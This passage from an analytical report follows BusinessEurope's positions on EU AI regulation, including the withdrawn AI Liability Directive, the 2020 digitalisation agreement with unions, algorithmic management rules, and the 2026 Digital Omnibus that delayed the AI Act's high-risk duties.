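Governments' lack of interest seems the most convincing explanation, because it began long before Vance spoke. But Poland, which held the Council presidency, was still willing to work on the proposal. Parliament's internal market committee called the law premature and unnecessary, but only in May 2025, after the Commission had announced its decision.

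The EU adopted the strict liability law that BusinessEurope disliked and withdrew the fault-based AI Liability Directive (AILD), which the group had partly welcomed. BusinessEurope had warned in 2023 that a company might face different liability for the same AI system in different countries. Nannini's *When Less Regulation Means More Complexity* argues that the withdrawal leaves companies with 27 national regimes. A Verfassungsblog article argues that victims lose more than companies, which would have needed experts in national law even with the AILD.

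### The 2020 agreement with the unions

As a social partner, BusinessEurope signed a framework agreement on digitalisation in June 2020 with the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) and two other employers' organisations, SMEunited and CEEP (now SGI Europe). The agreement covers digital skills, contact outside working hours, AI and surveillance (European social partners, 2020).

The signatories agreed that human control over AI "should be guaranteed in the workplace". Employers should assess a system's risks, prevent unfair bias and be able to explain the system in as much detail as its consequences require. They should collect data for a concrete purpose, not "simply because it is possible". When employers use AI in decisions on hiring, promotion or dismissal, an affected worker can ask for human intervention or contest the decision. But most of this comes under the heading "measures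 to be considered", so employers have much freedom in applying it.

The agreement is "autonomous", meaning the signatories carry it out themselves rather than asking the EU to turn it into law. Their national members had three years to implement it in ways that suited their country, sector or company, and reported on progress each year. If a country's organisations had done nothing after four years, the European signatories would help them decide how to proceed, but the agreement sets no penalty.

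The first implementation report, *Implementation of the ETUC/BusinessEurope/SMEunited/SGI Europe Framework agreement on Digitalisation* (2021), and the 2022 edition both list an Austrian law on working from home that employers and unions had negotiated with the government. The law requires a written agreement between employer and employee but covers only work in private homes. This is weak evidence that the framework agreement has changed how employers use AI, and Austria acted through legislation, even if the EU did not. A third edition followed in 2023, and the European social partners planned to adopt a full report in 2024.

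### Algorithmic management

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting shifts or rating performance. The EU's Platform Work Directive regulates it on digital labour platforms, such as delivery and ride-hailing apps. The directive gives workers the right to be informed about automated systems, to have a human review significant decisions and to contest decisions that affect their working conditions. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026).

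BusinessEurope asked for cuts to the directive in its July 2025 paper on digital rules. It complained that platforms have to produce several assessments because the AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the directive all govern the same task-allocation software. It proposed a single risk assessment that would satisfy all three laws, which could save work without reducing anyone's rights.

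Other requests in the paper would reduce workers' rights. BusinessEurope wanted to limit the directive's bans on processing certain data. It described some of these bans as stricter than the GDPR, so they do more than duplicate it. It also wanted to end the duty to give workers and their representatives the platform's data protection impact assessment, arguing in part that these documents are "very technical and complex". Representatives need the assessment before they can ask an expert to explain it.

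For other employers, BusinessEurope opposes any new EU law on algorithmic management. In *Algorithmic management at work* (2023) it accepted that more transparency was necessary, but said that an EU initiative "should not take the form of new European legislation", partly because few traditional workplaces used algorithmic management. By January 2026 it was arguing that the practice was "already firmly embedded in corporate workflows" and that new rules would disrupt it (BusinessEurope (2026)). Use may well have grown since 2023, but it is hard to see what level of use BusinessEurope would accept as a reason for a law.

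The January 2026 paper replied to the Commission's consultation on a planned Quality Jobs Act. In it, BusinessEurope lists ten EU laws that already apply to AI at work, from the GDPR to the Working Time Directive, and concludes that more are unnecessary. It proposes a tool that would gather the existing requirements in one place, investment in skills, and simpler guidance for small companies. It calls the Platform Work Directive "over-prescriptive" and says it cannot be the benchmark for other employers. The German employers' federation BDA separately made a similar argument in *AI at work* (2026), saying that too many EU laws already regulate the subject.

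Labour law scholars Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that these laws leave gaps. A system can comply with the GDPR and still set unreasonable targets, and the AI Act does not apply to software outside its definition of AI. BusinessEurope supports the second point in its own paper, where it says that algorithmic management extends "beyond AI applications". Some of the other laws on its list, such as those on working time and safety, could still apply to a punishing schedule, but they would not necessarily entitle a worker to know how the software set it.

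BusinessEurope also warns that new obligations would slow the adoption of AI and hurt productivity. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, in which consulting workers preserved the productivity gains and improved job quality. Three firms are too few to settle the question, and consultation is only one of the duties a law might impose.

ETUC wants binding rules. industriAll Europe, a federation of industrial unions, reports that ETUC asked the Commission to regulate algorithmic management "based on the human in control principle". BusinessEurope endorsed that principle in 2020, so the two sides disagree mainly about whether to make it enforceable. After a December 2025 vote in Parliament, ETUC said unions were reporting automated dismissals, invasive surveillance and more intense work, according to another industriAll Europe page.

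In that vote, on 17 December, Parliament used *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025) to ask the Commission to propose a law and to call for effective human oversight of all decisions that algorithmic management systems take or support. The Commission's answer was vague. According to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work*, it promised to focus on enforcing and clarifying existing law and to consider "targeted complementary measures" where necessary.

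The Commission opened a second round of consultation with employers and unions on 20 July 2026, with algorithmic management among its five subjects (European Commission). ETUC replied that non-legislative measures would not be enough. The Commission had not published a proposal by the end of November. According to Aloisi and De Stefano, Roxana Mînzatu, the executive vice-president in charge, hoped it would adopt one in early December, with a chapter on algorithmic management.

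## Why did it ask for a delay in 2025, and what did it get?

On 17 July 2025 BusinessEurope asked the EU to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties by at least 24 months. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which Parliament and the Council adopted in June 2026, postponed them by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III and by 12 months for products under Annex I. It also took machinery out of the high-risk rules that apply directly.

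### The July 2025 requests

BusinessEurope asked for a delay in a single line of *Simplifying the EU Digital Rulebook*, its paper listing overlaps between digital laws. The one reason it gave was that companies would have six months to work out which of their systems the law covered and to adapt them, since the Commission's guidelines on high-risk systems were due in February 2026 and the duties would start that August.

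Energy companies had even less time. AI that serves as a safety component in critical infrastructure is high-risk under Annex III, but the EU has no common list of what counts as critical. Governments had until July 2026 to name their critical entities under a separate directive, a month before the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to begin. BusinessEurope wanted a common list and enough time to act on it.

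These are good reasons for some delay, but they don't explain why it should be 24 months, and they are much stronger for Annex III than for Annex I. The Annex I duties were not due until August 2027, so a maker of lifts or medical devices already had 18 months after the guidelines to prepare.

The lack of harmonised standards is a better argument for delay. In the same paper, BusinessEurope used it against the timetable of the Cyber Resilience Act, but not against that of the AI Act. Without a standard, a company has to decide for itself what the AI Act's requirements mean in practice and then defend its answer to an authority. According to the European Parliament briefing *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), there were still no harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements in November 2025, and many governments were late in naming the authorities that would enforce those requirements.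 The guidelines were late too. Companies could have tried to comply in August 2026, but without most of the help the Act was meant to provide.

BusinessEurope's other AI requests were narrower. One concerned radio equipment, such as phones and connected toys. BusinessEurope argued that AI in this equipment should not count as high-risk if the manufacturer follows harmonised standards, because the manufacturer then does not need the independent check that defines the high-risk class for products. The Commission considered the AI high-risk whether or not the manufacturer used such standards, and BusinessEurope feared that this would set a precedent for other products. BusinessEurope's reading is arguably closer to the wording of the Act, but under it two identical safety functions could fall into different classes because their makers had chosen different routes to approval.

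BusinessEurope also objected to a fixed template for post-market monitoring plans, which set out how a provider will track its high-risk system's performance after sale. It wanted companies to design plans to suit their own technology. An optional template would probably have met that concern while still helping small firms that have never written one.

Finally, it wanted a "grace period" for the GPAI Code of Practice.

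### Who asked first?

Other businesses asked for a delay before BusinessEurope did. In a letter on 3 July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, called for a "two-year clock-stop", as Kroet (2025) reports in *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act*. They acted through the EU AI Champions Initiative, which is separate from BusinessEurope. DIGITALEUROPE (2026) dates its own campaign for a simpler AI Act to early 2025. CCIA Europe and Poland's government also favoured a delay that year. When BusinessEurope published its paper two weeks after the letter, Agence Europe described it as "jumping on the European regulatory simplification bandwagon" in *BusinessEurope concerned about consequences of fragmentation of Europe’s digital regulatory framework*.

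The company heads asked for more than BusinessEurope did on general-purpose AI (GPAI). They wanted a pause in the duties for GPAI models, which were due to start a month later. BusinessEurope's request covered only the voluntary Code and would have changed little. Model makers already had a grace period of a kind, because the Commission could not enforce the GPAI duties against new models until August 2026 or against existing ones until August 2027.

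In September 2025, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential 2024 report on EU competitiveness, joined the calls for a delay. He had few complaints about the GPAI rules but wanted to pause the high-risk stage "until we better understand the drawbacks", according to Kroet and Genovese in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*. He gave no end date. More than 50 organisations, including Access Now and the consumer organisation BEUC, had warned against any delay in July, saying there was no credible evidence that deregulation was necessary or would work.

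### The Commission's proposal

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI on 19 November 2025. Under its plan, the Annex III duties would start six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other compliance tools were available, and the Annex I duties 12 months after. Even if the tools never became available, the Annex III duties would start on 2 December 2027 and the Annex I duties on 2 August 2028.

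The proposal also dropped the monitoring template, as BusinessEurope had asked. It included changes that BusinessEurope had not requested in July, too. For example, companies would no longer have to make sure that their staff understood AI. Niestadt reports that the Commission put the total savings at up to €429.5 million a year, with more than half coming from the change on staff training. The delay accounted for between €68 million and €204 million.

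The Commission did not carry out a separate impact assessment because it considered the amendments technical. In 2022, BusinessEurope had demanded a full assessment before the EU regulated general-purpose AI, but it did not ask for one here. In BusinessEurope's *Digital Omnibus proposals* (2025), Beyrer welcomed the "flexibility given to the AI Act implementation" and said the measures should be strengthened, without saying how. He also called the package a matter of "democratic responsiveness", not of "yielding to external pressure". He may have meant pressure from Washington, since President Trump had recently threatened tariffs on countries that regulate American technology companies.

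In January 2026 BusinessEurope merged its 2025 requests into one document, the "Omnibook", with almost 140 proposals on subjects from carbon tariffs to taxation. BusinessEurope (2026) says the suggestions "stand as they were proposed", so the AI requests from July presumably carried over, including the 24-month delay, although the Commission had by then proposed less. At the launch, Beyrer said the results of the EU's simplification programme as a whole "do not yet match the scale and urgency of the challenge" (BusinessEurope, 2026).

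The following month Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, met BusinessEurope's Digital Economy Working Group. Members told her where they thought quick adoption was essential, according to BusinessEurope's *The Digital Rulebook at a turning point* (2026). The timing was useful because the Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March and Parliament's lead committees theirs on 18 March. But BusinessEurope's short account of the meeting includes no specific request on AI.

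BusinessEurope's digital adviser, Svetlana Stoilova, restated its wish for later Annex I and Annex III deadlines in its podcast *Navigating Europe's digital rulebook*. Discussing the burden of regulation more broadly, she cited OECD figures showing that 3.9% of workers in Europe dealt with compliance in 2023, while 1.7% worked in research and development. The compliance figure covers every kind of regulation, and the AI Act was not yet law in 2023.

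### Where the members differed

BusinessEurope did not sign the main industry statement on the omnibus, DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026), published on 12 March. Three of BusinessEurope's members, BDI, Svenskt Näringsliv and EK (the Finnish federation), signed it in their own names. FEDIL, the Luxembourg federation, did not sign.

The signatories wanted the EU to pass the delay as a separate, fast-track law, as it had done in 2025 for company sustainability reporting. They also wanted to move product laws from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as medical devices and radio equipment. For products under Section B, such as aircraft, the requirements apply only once the EU writes them into that sector's rules.

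The statement cites an initial compliance cost of up to €319,000 for a small company with a high-risk system and attributes the figure to the Commission's original impact assessment. Niestadt reports that the assessment's maximum for companies was €10,000, and adds that the Commission now thinks several of its estimates were too low. The two figures presumably measure different things, but the gap is large enough to warrant caution about both.

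BDI asked for the same 24 months as BusinessEurope and then for a good deal more. In BDI's *Digital Fitness Check* (2026), it called for:

- a 24-month deferral of fines
- an end to the fundamental rights impact assessment, which it said duplicated the data protection assessment under the GDPR
- a definition of AI in which the ability to adapt is essential
- a more flexible threshold for GPAI models with systemic risk

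The new definition could have removed some systems from the Act altogether, if their behaviour is fixed before sale.

FEDIL and Svenskt Näringsliv asked for slightly less time than BusinessEurope. Both belong to B9+, a group of 12 national business confederations, which proposed starting high-risk duties on 2 August 2028. This is the earliest date that BusinessEurope's request implies for Annex III, and a year before the earliest date it implies for Annex I. The first recommendation in FEDIL's own *Position paper on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) was for legal certainty about the timetable.

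Businesses also disagreed about the Commission's conditional dates. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the duties to start only when standards and guidance were available. BDI and CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates, and CCIA Europe proposed 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. A fixed date is easier to plan for, but the duties would apply even if the standards weren't ready. Under the conditional version, the Commission could have started the Annex III duties with six months' notice, but BDI says a company typically needs at least 12 months to implement a single standard.

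### The new dates

Parliament and the Council both preferred fixed dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted during the negotiations. They reached a deal on 7 May 2026. Parliament approved it on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, about five weeks before the Annex III duties would have begun.

| | Original date | BusinessEurope's request | Commission's proposal | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
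| Annex III (listed uses) | August 2026 | August 2028 or later | December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I (products) | August 2027 | August 2029 or later | August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

The original dates come from Linklaters' summary of the changes, and the agreed dates come from Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. BusinessEurope asked for a 24-month delay without naming dates, so its column adds 24 months to the original dates.

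An employer that uses software to rank job applicants therefore has 16 more months before it must assign a competent person to oversee the software. For some systems the effect will last much longer, because the Act exempts most systems that are already on the market when the high-risk duties start, until someone substantially modifies them. Each month of delay adds to the number of exempt systems. BDI points out that, according to a recital in the Commission's proposal, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. On that reading, a company could launch a recruitment tool in November 2027 and sell it for years without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it made no substantial changes.

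### Machinery, other products and GPAI

The largest substantive change moved machinery from Section A of Annex I to Section B. Machinery makers now follow the EU's machinery law, and the Commission can add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that law, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). A Reuters report republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre links the change to calls from Siemens and ASML. BusinessEurope had argued since 2021 that the AI Act should not duplicate product law, but its AI requests in July 2025 did not include removing machinery.

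In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, the union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) describe a forklift whose AI should brake before a collision but fails to recognise a colleague who steps out from behind some boxes. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to move the AI Act's safeguards into machinery law. Ståhl and Romani object that manufacturers can rely on standards in the meantime, because standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

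The machinery carve-out only partly explains the gap. The AI Act's duties for other Annex I products don't start until August 2028 either, so the forklift driver would have had to wait anyway. But the carve-out has made it less certain what rules will apply after that wait, because they now depend on what the Commission writes.

Medical devices, toys and lifts stayed in Section A. The Commission can limit the AI Act's application where a sector's own law has similar requirements for AI. This is close to BusinessEurope's general argument about overlap, but companies must wait for the Commission to use the power. Radio equipment appears to have got only the later date, not the narrower reading that BusinessEurope wanted.

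BusinessEurope's members did not get relief from the duty to register Annex III systems that companies consider exempt from the high-risk class. B9+ had called for the duty to be removed or reduced, and the Commission had proposed removing it, but the final law restored it, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. The omnibus also gave governments an extra year, until August 2027, to set up the regulatory sandboxes that BusinessEurope had once lobbied to make compulsory.

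The omnibus did not change the duties for GPAI models, in force since August 2025, or the threshold that BDI wanted to revise. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026 as planned. The omnibus did clarify when the Commission's AI Office, rather than a national authority, supervises an AI system built by the same company as the model inside it.

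### Too much or too little?

Shortly before the Commission published the proposal, civil society groups and trade unions called on it to halt any attempt to reopen the AI Act. BEUC later said the changes went far beyond "targeted modification", and objected to the delay and the weaker rules on staff training. The EU's data protection authorities supported the general aim but opposed ending registration, which may help explain why registration survived. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl also criticised the omnibus.

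Table.Media's *Trilogue outcome on the AI Omnibus* (2026) reports that businesses unanimously welcomed the later deadlines, but that industry associations had wanted more changes for industrial AI. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) calls the result a major win for manufacturers and a missed opportunity for medical technology. It estimates that the machinery change saves a typical small company up to €600,000 in duplicated costs in the first year. In the March statement, however, DIGITALEUROPE and its co-signatories had used the same figure for the whole initial cost of compliance. The saving is that large only if all of a company's work under the AI Act duplicates work it already does under machinery law.

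BusinessEurope does not appear to have published a reaction to the deal. The legal scholar Raposo, who thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) and says they only give Brussels more time.

Her complaint and BEUC's can both be right. Outside machinery, most of the high-risk requirements are unchanged, so companies will face much the same costs in 2027 and 2028 as they would have earlier, while the people the requirements protect have to wait.

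### The separate omnibus on data

On the same day in November 2025, the Commission proposed a second law, the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR and other rules on data and cybersecurity. It is easy to confuse with the AI law, partly because it also affects AI. For example, it would confirm that companies can rely on "legitimate interest" to train AI on personal data, and so do not always need consent.

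BusinessEurope has been much more outspoken about this proposal. On 27 May 2026, less than three weeks after the AI deal, Beyrer complained in an open letter that the Council's drafts were reducing the data omnibus to "a symbolic change" (BusinessEurope, *Europe pioneered digital regulation. Now it is time to pioneer regulatory maturity*, 2026). He also objected that governments had removed the clause on AI training because it had no impact assessment, while keeping other clauses that had none either. In June Svenskt Näringsliv went further and urged governments to stop the proposal so that negotiators could return to the Commission's original ambition (*Näringslivets uppmaning till medlemsstaterna*, 2026).

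By early December 2026 Parliament had paused its work on the data omnibus because its largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided, according to Svenskt Näringsliv's *Digital Omnibus*. The Nordic business federations had responded with seven amendments. The AI omnibus, by contrast, is law, and the Annex III duties are due to start in a year.
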